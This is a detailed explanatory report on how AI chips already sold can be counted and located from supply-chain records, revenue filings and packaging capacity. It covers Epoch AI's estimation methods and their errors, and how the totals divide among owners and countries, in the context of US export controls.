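# Finding AI chips already sold: what supply-chain records can and cannot show

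## What has to be counted, and who keeps the records

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers. Examples include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the best-known, Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in late 2022. Companies have bought millions of these chips. Those sold worldwide by January 2026 had a combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI. No government required the buyers to register them. Anyone who wants to know where the chips are can ask the companies that hold them, or work it out from records that other firms and public offices kept for their own reasons, such as invoices, factory files, customs declarations and repair tickets.

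Governments want to find AI chips already sold mainly because of export controls. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and large-scale smuggling undermines those rules, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. But most of the remedies under discussion address future exports and transfers. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill, would require a way of checking where certain chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Under that wording, a chip that has been in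 the same foreign rack since 2023 and stays there does not seem to be covered.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips of its two main generations by October 2025, so the tool covers roughly one in seventy of those, and a smaller share of the larger stock that exists now. A register that starts with new sales would also need a starting record of the older chips, which nobody has.

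### One H100, from wafer to rack

The H100 starts on a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips that other companies design. One wafer yields dozens of AI-chip dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. TSMC keeps a production record for each batch of wafers and bills Nvidia for what it ships.

Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight more weeks. In the packaging step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, machines mount the die and several stacks of fast memory on a common base. The packaging plant records how many packages work, and the memory supplier (SK Hynix, for instance) records how many stacks it delivered. Some packages fail, and their dies and memory are scrapped together, so the foundry's count of dies is always somewhat higher than the number of sellable chips. Epoch AI's cost model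 includes an allowance for these losses.

Nvidia records finished chips in its inventory. It keeps the unit counts in its internal ledgers and publishes only the inventory's value, measured at production cost. The total was $21.4 billion in January 2026, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. By 26 July it had grown to $31.6 billion, according to the company's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026).

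The chip then goes onto a module, and in the common design eight modules go onto one large board. Nvidia sells at several of these stages. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 describes deliveries of "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules". Nvidia and the buyer both keep the invoice and shipping record from the sale. "Sold" here means delivered, because US accounting rules let a company report the revenue only once it has delivered the goods, as Epoch AI notes.

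Nvidia calls the companies that pay it direct customers. These include distributors, server makers, cloud providers, AI developers and system integrators. Indirect customers get the chips after a direct customer has resold them. Server makers do most of the assembly. OEMs such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own brand, while ODMs such as Foxconn build them for other companies. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that only 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from servers it packaged itself.

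The server maker installs the board in a chassis with ordinary processors, power supplies and network cards, and records which numbered parts went into which numbered server. This build record is the first to link a particular chip to a particular machine. Nvidia's annual report says that some direct customers have outside integrators complete the build, and the build record may then be held by a firm that never bought anything from Nvidia.

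The server may pass from the factory through a distributor, who keeps an invoice for the resale. If it crosses a border, the exporter and the importer each file a customs declaration, and the customs authorities of the two countries keep those. The carrier keeps proof of delivery, which includes an address. The cloud company then enters the server in its asset register and installs it in a rack. After that, outsiders tend to hear of the chip again only if it breaks or the owner sells it.

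The asset register is the best record in the supply chain for locating a chip, but it is the one record that only the owner can provide.

### Dies, packages, boards, servers, racks

TSMC counts dies, Nvidia's sales staff may count modules or whole racks, and a customs broker may count crates. These counts differ by large factors, especially for newer hardware. The table compares a standard H100 server with a GB200 NVL72, the rack in which Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the successor to Hopper, the H100's generation.

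| Unit counted | One H100 server | One GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Computing dies | 8 | 144 |
| Packages (finished chips) | 8 | 72 |
| Boards or modules as sold | 1 board of eight | 36 modules of two |
| Complete systems | 1 | 1 |

A shipping document for "100 units" could thus stand for 100 chips, for 800 in H100 servers, or for 7,200 in racks.

Mistakes of this kind have already nearly entered the public figures. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's term for its AI chips) through October, excluding China. A Blackwell package holds two dies, and Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies for that generation, so the 6 million are 3 million chips. Someone who added his two numbers as given would get 10 million chips instead of 7 million, and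 would then search data centers for 3 million chips that don't exist.

The package is the sensible unit for a search because it is what the factory fits into a server, and a thief or smuggler cannot usefully divide it.

### Why a total in H100-equivalents is no count of chips

Chips of different makes vary so much in power that a plain count says little about what their owners can do with them. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the largest public database of its kind, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

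*H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)*

The figure counts "dense" operations, so it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. The total for a mixed stock is the sum of the totals for each model.

Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match one H100, so the total is about 930,000 H100e. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so 400,000 of them would equal 920,000 H100e. The two totals are nearly the same, but the Amazon fleet has three and a half times as many chips. An inspector who knew only the H100e total would not know how many chips to look for.

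The conversion to H100e is approximate because it uses chips' specifications on paper, and real performance varies. Chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic are counted at their 16-bit speed. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B, a leading Chinese chip, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second depending on the variant. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. None of this affects a count of packages, which is what matters for enforcing a rule about particular chips, though H100e is the better measure of how much computing a country or company could muster.

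### Sold, owned, in which country, in which building

People who ask "where are the chips?" may be asking any of four things, and the records get thinner with each.

The number of AI chips sold is the easiest figure to establish, because a handful of chipmakers made nearly all the sales and each knows its own total. Outsiders have to estimate it, but they have only a few companies to examine.

It is harder to tell who owns the chips, because server makers and distributors resell them. Owners are also not always users. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only owners, and Epoch warns that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious examples. Nvidia even rents back some of the chips it has sold, to supply its own cloud service.

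The country where the chips are located is harder still to determine, and Nvidia's published revenue breakdown can easily mislead because it is based on where customers have their headquarters. Much of the revenue is attributed to Taiwan, where many server makers are based, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. Even that estimate only shows where the end customers are based. An American cloud firm could put its servers in Ireland or Malaysia without changing the revenue table.

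Another question is which building the chips are in. Knowing the building also identifies the country, whereas a customs entry can prove that a server reached Malaysia without showing which data center there has it. The building is also the only one of the four answers that an inspector could act on, but it goes out of date whenever somebody moves a rack to another building.

### What counts as the owner's cooperation

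Owner cooperation means anything the present holder of a chip must do or allow, such as answering a survey, opening a site or running reporting software. Most current proposals depend on it. The Chip Security Act as drafted would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspectors need the holder to let them in, and a chip that signals its position needs an operator who keeps it connected and does not alter the software. Fleet Intelligence also needs this cooperation from operators, and under a November 2026 plan, Nvidia would require some overseas cloud companies to run it.

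A company that has diverted chips, meaning it sent them to a place or user other than the one declared, has a strong incentive to lie or refuse to answer, so records held by others are valuable. A server maker, for example, writes its build record before the current owner has the machine, and the owner cannot edit it.

Public companies' own filings fall between records that need the chip holder's cooperation and records that don't. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, and Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips comes from its earnings release. In both cases the holder is the source, so in a strict sense it has cooperated. But the company has already published the statement for investors, so nobody has to request it. It seems right to treat such filings as available without cooperation, though the law requires a listed company to report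 only its capital spending, not its number of chips. Epoch AI also notes that Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan.

Chip counts are harder to check when a company designs chips for its own use. When Nvidia sells to a cloud company, both companies record the sale, and one set of records can be checked against the other. Google designs its own TPUs but buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture, so Broadcom's revenue provides outside evidence about Google's purchases. Amazon both designs and owns its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2 rests mainly on what Amazon has chosen to disclose.

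### The sum

Two lines of arithmetic connect the sales total to the chips that nobody can find:

*chips in service = chips sold − chips in stock or in transit − chips retired*

*chips not placed = chips in service − chips matched to a location*

Chips in service make up the installed base. Every term has to refer to the same models and date and use the same unit, which should be packages.

The stock to subtract, which is the middle term of the first line, depends on where the count began. Nvidia's revenue already excludes chips in Nvidia's own warehouse, so a count based on revenue should not subtract them again. For example, Reuters reported that about 700,000 H200s (an H100 with more memory) were there at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese buyers. A revenue-based count does need to subtract stock further down the supply chain, such as boards at a server maker or crates in a data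 center that is still waiting for power. A count that began with TSMC's output would have to subtract Nvidia's stock as well. Company statements do not always make clear which stage the chips have reached. Amazon described its Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI aims to count delivered chips, whether or not they are online, and does not subtract retirements, so its totals belong at the start of the first line and are not estimates of the installed base.

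In an invented example, a chipmaker has sold 1,000,000 chips of one model. Of these, 60,000 are in stock or transit and owners have retired 20,000, which leaves 920,000 in service. Investigators can match 700,000 of those to known buildings, so 220,000 remain unplaced. Most of the 220,000 may be held legally by buyers such as universities, banks and small cloud companies, which rarely announce what they have bought. Any smuggled chips would also be among the 220,000, unless the smuggler's papers were good enough to get them matched to a building they never reached.

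The weakness of this method is that errors in any of the other figures change the number of unplaced chips. Suppose true sales were 950,000, 5% below the estimate. The number of unplaced chips would fall from 220,000 to 170,000, so overestimated sales would account for nearly a quarter of the original number. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, although it is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in the rest. At the bottom of an interval that wide, sales would be about 667,000, and the calculation would give minus 113,000 unplaced chips.

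## Estimating how many chips were sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but only occasionally states how many chips it has sold, so outsiders have to work back from the money. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical notes to its sales database, explains how to do this. For each chip model in each quarter, the calculation is:

*chips sold = compute revenue × share of revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip*

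### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute, which is mostly chips and servers, and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses only compute revenue, which has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. It also subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and reached $111 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

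Dividing that revenue among chip models is harder because Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown. Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks in earnings reports and calls. For example, Nvidia said Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI counts H200s with H100s and treats sales of the cheaper L40 as zero.

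A simplified estimate for fiscal 2025 starts by taking 3% off Nvidia's compute revenue, which leaves about $99 billion. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, brought in about 13% of that, or $13 billion, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion. The remaining $75 billion came from H100s and H200s. At $28,200 each, Epoch AI's central price for 2024, that makes 2.67 million chips. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's database add up to almost exactly the same number for calendar 2024. A price of $25,000 would give 3 million chips, and $32,000 would give about 2.35 million.

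Those two prices are the ends of Epoch AI's range for 2024. To account for uncertainty, a program repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. The median result becomes the estimate, and the span from the 5th to the 95th percentile becomes the 90% interval. For the third quarter of 2024, this gives 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The interval runs from about 15% below the estimate to 18% above it, much tighter than the factor of 1.5 typical of the database as a whole.

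Adding up many quarters narrows the interval further only if the errors in different quarters are unrelated, and they may well be related. If Epoch AI's price is 10% too high in every quarter, every count is about 9% too low, and so is the total.

### What an H100 cost

Nvidia stopped publishing list prices for its top AI products years ago. Epoch AI thinks the last one may have been $199,000, in 2020, for a server with eight A100s (the generation before Hopper). Evidence on H100 prices comes from journalists and analysts, who do not always separate the price of a chip from the price of a server.

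SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in May 2023 that the eight chips in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and that the whole server cost about $34,000 per chip. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, but did not specify whether that included a server. By September 2024, SemiAnalysis had told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia had cut the price to $20,000 to $23,000.

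Better evidence came from Jensen Huang in late 2025. Along with his figure of 4 million Hoppers, he gave the revenue from them, $100 billion, again leaving out China. That works out at $25,000 per chip. But when Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported compute revenue by model, it gets about $126 billion for the same chips. The number of Hoppers depends heavily on which revenue figure and which price one believes:

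| Hopper revenue | Chips at $25,000 | Chips at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Huang) | 4.0 million | 3.3 million |
| $126 billion (Epoch AI) | 5.0 million | 4.2 million |

If the $126 billion figure is right, a price of $25,000 per chip implies about 5 million chips, which Huang would hardly have called 4 million. A price of $30,000 implies 4.2 million, which he might easily have rounded down. The price would have to be $31,500 to give exactly 4 million.

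The $26 billion gap has several possible causes. One is sales of the L40, but an analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of these for 2023. Another is the ordinary processors, casing and power supplies that Nvidia sells as part of complete servers. One parts estimate puts an H100 server at 38% more than its eight chips, so the other parts make up a little over a quarter of the server's price. If a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from complete servers, as a 2023 estimate had it, those parts accounted for 5 or 6% of that revenue, or about $7 billion of the $126 billion. Huang's figure may also have included that money, in which case the parts explain none of the gap. Most of the gap must then come from rounding, or from Epoch AI crediting Hopper with another generation's revenue.

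### Checking the model against Nvidia's own totals

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, 8% more than Huang's figure of 4 million. For Blackwell it gives 2.54 million, 15% less than Nvidia's 3 million (which Huang stated as 6 million because he was counting dies). The two estimates total 6.84 million, only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million, because the overcount and the undercount nearly cancel.

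The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Epoch found a bug that had made its program use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug raised Epoch's estimate of the number of Hoppers above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it had been. This was a sensible use of the best evidence available, but Epoch can no longer use Huang's figure to test the result because it used that figure to set the price.

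Epoch AI mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the Blackwell error is probably a better test of the method. Rounding cannot explain that error, since the estimated 2.54 million packages hold about 5.1 million dies, and Huang said 6 million. Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce both errors, but the 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent only about $9 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, that would buy about 220,000 Blackwell packages, about half of the shortfall.

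Price probably explains the rest. Nvidia sells most Blackwells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, so estimates range from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Dividing the rack price by 72 overstates the chip price, because a rack also contains a lot of networking equipment, which Nvidia books outside compute revenue. Dividing compute revenue by that inflated price then gives too few chips. Epoch AI allows for this with a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for its successor, the GB300. The midpoints of those ranges average about $39,000. With the $9 billion moved over from Hopper, an average price of $36,000 would yield Nvidia's figure of 3 million chips.

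None of these totals separates the H100 from the H200, which matters to anyone searching for only one of them. In a separate analysis of memory shipments, Epoch AI estimated the number of H200s at about 2 million, based partly on an export rule. In January 2026 the United States capped H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales. Bloomberg reported that shipments to China could reach 1 million, which implies US sales of about 2 million.

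### Google's TPUs

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, but it buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI can start from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024. Its executives have said that custom AI processors make up 65–70% of such revenue and networking the rest, which puts processor revenue at $8–8.5 billion. The other large customer was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Meta had to disclose this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. That leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google.

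There is no market price to divide by, so Epoch AI builds one from the parts. It adds up the costs of the die, the memory, the packaging, and the power hardware and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

*price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)*

Epoch AI assumes a margin of 50–65%, based on hints from earnings calls and one analyst's estimate. A chip that costs $5,000 to make, roughly the figure for the seventh-generation TPU, would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. Outside estimates of the TPU's price run from $8,000 to $13,000.

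Uncertainty about which TPUs Broadcom was making is a bigger problem. A billion dollars buys about 240,000 sixth-generation chips at $4,100 each, or 83,000 seventh-generation chips at $12,000. Epoch AI's split between versions relies heavily on conversations with experts, because Google and the press have published little. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch shifted the mix toward newer chips and lowered the margins it assumed. These changes raised its count of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

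Epoch AI's count of TPUs has been steadier than its H100e total, which helps anyone trying to find the chips. Its figures for 2024 come to about 2.2 million TPUs, not far short of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s, though the TPUs had only about 730,000 H100e of computing power.

This method is getting less reliable as Broadcom gains customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all growing. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the fourth quarter, more than it earned from AI chips in all of fiscal 2025. Subtracting one customer's disclosed spending from Broadcom's AI chip revenue no longer isolates Google's spending, and some TPUs now go to Anthropic.

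### Amazon's Trainium2 and the largest known error

Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centers, so there is no selling price or sales revenue to work from. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the earlier version of Epoch's notes, instead used satellite images and Amazon's own statements. These suggested that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The authors judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A note in the database said they were "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

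On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced its figure of 1.4 million chips. Epoch's estimate had been 1.8 times the true number, which was well outside Epoch's range. Epoch corrected the database in March.

The estimate was too high because of two errors that compounded. Epoch AI now thinks the two campuses had about 1.03 million chips running at the end of 2025, not 1.3 million. The bigger error was assuming that the campuses had roughly half of Amazon's total, when they had 74%. There was some reason to expect many chips elsewhere, because the research firm Omdia had estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million custom chips in 2024, before the two campuses opened. But Omdia's figure did not separate Trainium2 from older models. Counting chips in known buildings gave a decent minimum for the total, but the guess about how many were in unknown buildings was too high.

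### AMD and the Chinese chipmakers

AMD reports its AI chip revenue together with revenue from ordinary server processors. Its most useful disclosure is that AI chip revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI has to guess the AI share of AMD's data-center revenue for each quarter, and its guesses range from 25% to 53%.

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is unusual in publishing unit counts. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025 across all products. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of these were small chips for devices outside data centers, based on that segment's revenue and an estimated price of 471 yuan per chip. Subtracting them leaves about 110,000 data-center chips, and even a large error in the small-chip estimate would hardly change that total.

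Huawei doesn't publish sales figures for its Ascend chips, and estimates for 2025 from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department vary widely. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is much more detailed than the others.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
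| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely within China. Huawei long depended on dies from TSMC, which it obtained through intermediaries because US rules barred TSMC from supplying it directly. If Huawei put a stockpiled TSMC die into an Ascend chip in 2025, a count of shipments would include that chip, but a count of purely Chinese production would not.

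The number of dies would be a useful check because it limits how many chips Huawei can have finished. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 together come to 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million working dies, plus any lost in packaging. TSMC's production records should show how many dies it supplied, though under the names of the intermediaries, but they would not show how many Huawei has used. Even an exact count of the dies used would not give the number of chips without the split between the two models.

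### Counting at the packaging plant

Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from packaging capacity, without using revenue or prices. TSMC makes almost all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and its CoWoS packaging lines can process only a limited number of wafers a month. An analyst estimates how many wafers the lines process, what share each customer has booked, how many packages fit on a wafer and how many of those work.

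Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker has booked 10,000 wafers for a quarter. If 30 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, it gets 285,000 chips. If its next model is twice as large and only 15 fit, the same booking produces 142,500. Product mix is therefore as much of a problem here as in the revenue method.

This approach did well for Trainium2. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million chips that year. SemiAnalysis thought 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of 1.375 million. Amazon's figure was 1.4 million. The packaging forecast, which You and colleagues cited as 1.1–1.4 million for 2025, seemed too low to them given what they believed about the two campuses. One good result doesn't prove much, especially for a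 forecast made before most of the chips existed. Still, the forecast came from evidence independent of the buildings and deserved more weight than it got.

Packaging estimates for Nvidia are mostly independent of the revenue method, because they use neither Nvidia's accounts nor its prices. Estimates for Google are less independent, because Epoch AI's parts-cost model for the TPU already uses TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of who has booked capacity. A packaging count for a given date also includes chips that have not yet been delivered, so it will be higher than a count of deliveries.

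Some supply-chain figures cannot be used to check estimates of chip sales because they are calculated from those estimates. Epoch AI's analysis of memory shipments multiplies the number of chips in its sales database by the memory bandwidth of each chip, so any error in the chip counts carries over to the memory figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components describes estimates of how much packaging, memory and logic capacity four chip designers used in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates can be used to check the sales figures only if they are based on suppliers' output rather than the number of chips sold.

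### The world total

The figure of more than 15 million H100e dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By then, Nvidia had published results only through October 2025. The figure also included the inflated Trainium2 estimate. Lowering that estimate from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million reduces the world total by about 740,000 H100e, or 5%.

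Epoch AI most recently put total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold in 2025. In an analysis of computing use, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100e were in operation at that date, assuming that chips take a quarter to install. The sales total excludes smaller product lines, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

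Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. About 4.5 million H100e were sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a chart from the data-graphics site Voronoi. Extrapolating at that growth rate adds nearly 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026 and brings the total to roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September. TPU shipments seem to have grown at about that pace, from 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped some 800,000 chips.

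### Which errors matter, and which figures are really separate

Price is the largest source of error for Nvidia. With Epoch AI's revenue figure, assuming a price of $25,000 per Hopper instead of $30,000 raises the estimate by 840,000 chips. Errors in the product mix affect the total less. Moving $10 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell removes about 340,000 Hoppers and adds about 255,000 Blackwells, so the total falls by fewer than 90,000. But the 340,000 would matter a lot to someone trying to account for every H100. Bundled servers are the smallest source of error, at 5 or 6% of revenue, and the direction of the error is known, since counting server parts as chips makes the total too high.

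Percentage errors are largest for the companies that sell no chips to outsiders, but those errors have less effect on estimates of the world's total computing power. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the H100-equivalents in Voronoi's chart, and Amazon supplied about 5%. A 10% error for Nvidia would shift that quarter's total by 6.5%, while a repeat of the error for Amazon's Trainium2 would shift it by about 4%.

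Agreement between two published figures is often weak evidence that they are right, because many of these figures share a source. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's count for that year is similar, at about 963,000, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch took its H20 price partly from the Reuters report. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership divides the same sales estimates among owners, so the owners' totals cannot confirm those estimates. The Decoder's total comes from Epoch AI. The *New York Times*, in an article that the newsletter *Weekly* quotes, relied on estimates from groups including Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis.

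Epoch AI's estimates also share a less visible source, SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI relies on it for the price of H100s and Blackwell racks, the growth of Trainium2 production, Anthropic's share of Trainium2 chips, and the number of Ascends. Some of SemiAnalysis's work rests on supply-chain research that outsiders cannot check, and a mistake in it could affect the estimates for Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei.

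## Dividing the total among owners

In its annual report, Nvidia attributes 22% of its fiscal 2026 revenue to one direct customer and 14% to another, but does not name them. Their names alone would not show who owns the chips, because many direct customers resell what they buy. If the larger customer is a server maker such as Foxconn, the chips it bought now belong to whoever ordered the servers.

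Sales to direct customers have become more concentrated. For fiscal 2024, Nvidia listed only one large direct customer, with 13% of revenue. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to April 2026, lists three, with 21%, 17% and 16%. Ownership hasn't necessarily become more concentrated too, since the change may only mean that a few firms now assemble most of the racks.

Nvidia does not invoice its indirect customers, so it estimates their share of revenue from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. Some of these customers, which it does not name, each account for 10% or more of its revenue. Nvidia has access to many more of the records than any outside analyst, so its estimates are probably the best available. In an estimate of sales through mid-2024, Epoch AI tried to match the anonymous direct customers with Bloomberg's figures for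 large technology companies, but could only narrow the biggest buyer's share to between 12% and 25%.

### What revenue "by country" means

Nvidia's revenue table groups sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. Nvidia adopted this method in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and applied it to earlier years too. For fiscal 2026, the table shows $149.6 billion for the United States, $42.3 billion for Taiwan, $19.7 billion for China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion for everywhere else.

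The Taiwanese figure is the only one for which Nvidia gives any information about end customers. Nvidia attributes 76% of the data-center revenue in that figure to customers based in the United States and Europe, which leaves 24% for customers based elsewhere. Even if all $42.3 billion were data-center revenue, that 24% would be $10.2 billion. About 84% of data-center revenue comes from compute, so at an average of $39,000 per Blackwell chip, the 24% would correspond to at most about 220,000 chips. An export-control investigator would want to know more about these chips than about those in the other 76%, but the table doesn't break them down further.

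Singapore has no row of its own, so revenue from its direct customers must be included in the $4.3 billion, which is 2% of revenue. Yet Nvidia has named Singapore, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as main sources of its "sovereign AI" business, a loose term for national AI projects outside the United States. According to Epoch AI, this business made up 15% of data-center revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. Direct customers based in those five countries paid for at most $4.3 billion of it, so the other $25 billion or so must have passed through direct customers based in the United States, Taiwan or China. The table therefore lists most of what these countries bought under other places, and it does not show how many of the chips are physically in Singapore.

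The Chinese row can mislead in the other direction. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia received $4.55 billion in revenue from customers based in China, although it shipped no Hopper data-center chips to China and had earned nothing under its licenses to sell H200s there. The row also includes gaming hardware and anything that resellers based in China passed on to other countries.

### Half the revenue, from four or five companies

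Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among owners by starting from Nvidia's statements about its largest end customers. From mid-2024 to early 2026, Nvidia repeatedly said these customers accounted for around half of its data-center revenue, but it did not always mean the same companies. "Large cloud service providers" presumably meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. "Hyperscalers", the word Nvidia used for the quarter to January 2026, meant those four plus Meta. If the four cloud companies account for half of the revenue, all five account for about 60%.

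Epoch AI assumes that these remarks include indirect purchases. That seems right, because so much hardware is sold through server makers that the cloud companies could hardly be buying half of it directly from Nvidia.

Nvidia began publishing the split in dollars in its report for the quarter to April 2026, which divides data-center revenue into "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". It has also recalculated some earlier quarters. Shares for the quarters ending in July and October 2025 follow from the growth rates that S&P Global (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) give for the same quarters a year later.

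| Quarter ending | Nvidia's description of the largest customers' share | Hyperscale share in the new split |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% |
| July 2025 | large cloud providers, about 50% | 59% |
| October 2025 | none | 69% |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% |
| April 2026 | hyperscalers, about 50% | 50% |

The columns are not fully consistent. In April 2025 the four cloud companies supposedly accounted for just under 50%, but the new category, which should contain them and Meta, has only 45%. Nvidia also said that hyperscaler revenue rose in the quarter to January 2026, whereas the new split shows it falling from about $35 billion to $33.8 billion. Nvidia must have defined the categories differently. It defines Hyperscale as revenue from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies", which could include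 firms outside the usual five.

In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of the company's data-center business came from customers other than the hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026). "About half" is also a loose description, because the actual share for that quarter was 45%, or $40.3 billion of $89 billion. The difference between 45% and 50% is more than $4 billion for the quarter.

### Splitting the half between companies

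Nvidia does not publish figures for individual hyperscalers, so dividing the total among them depends on analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. The research firm Omdia estimated chips instead of revenue, and its 2024 estimates for five companies total about 1.2 million.

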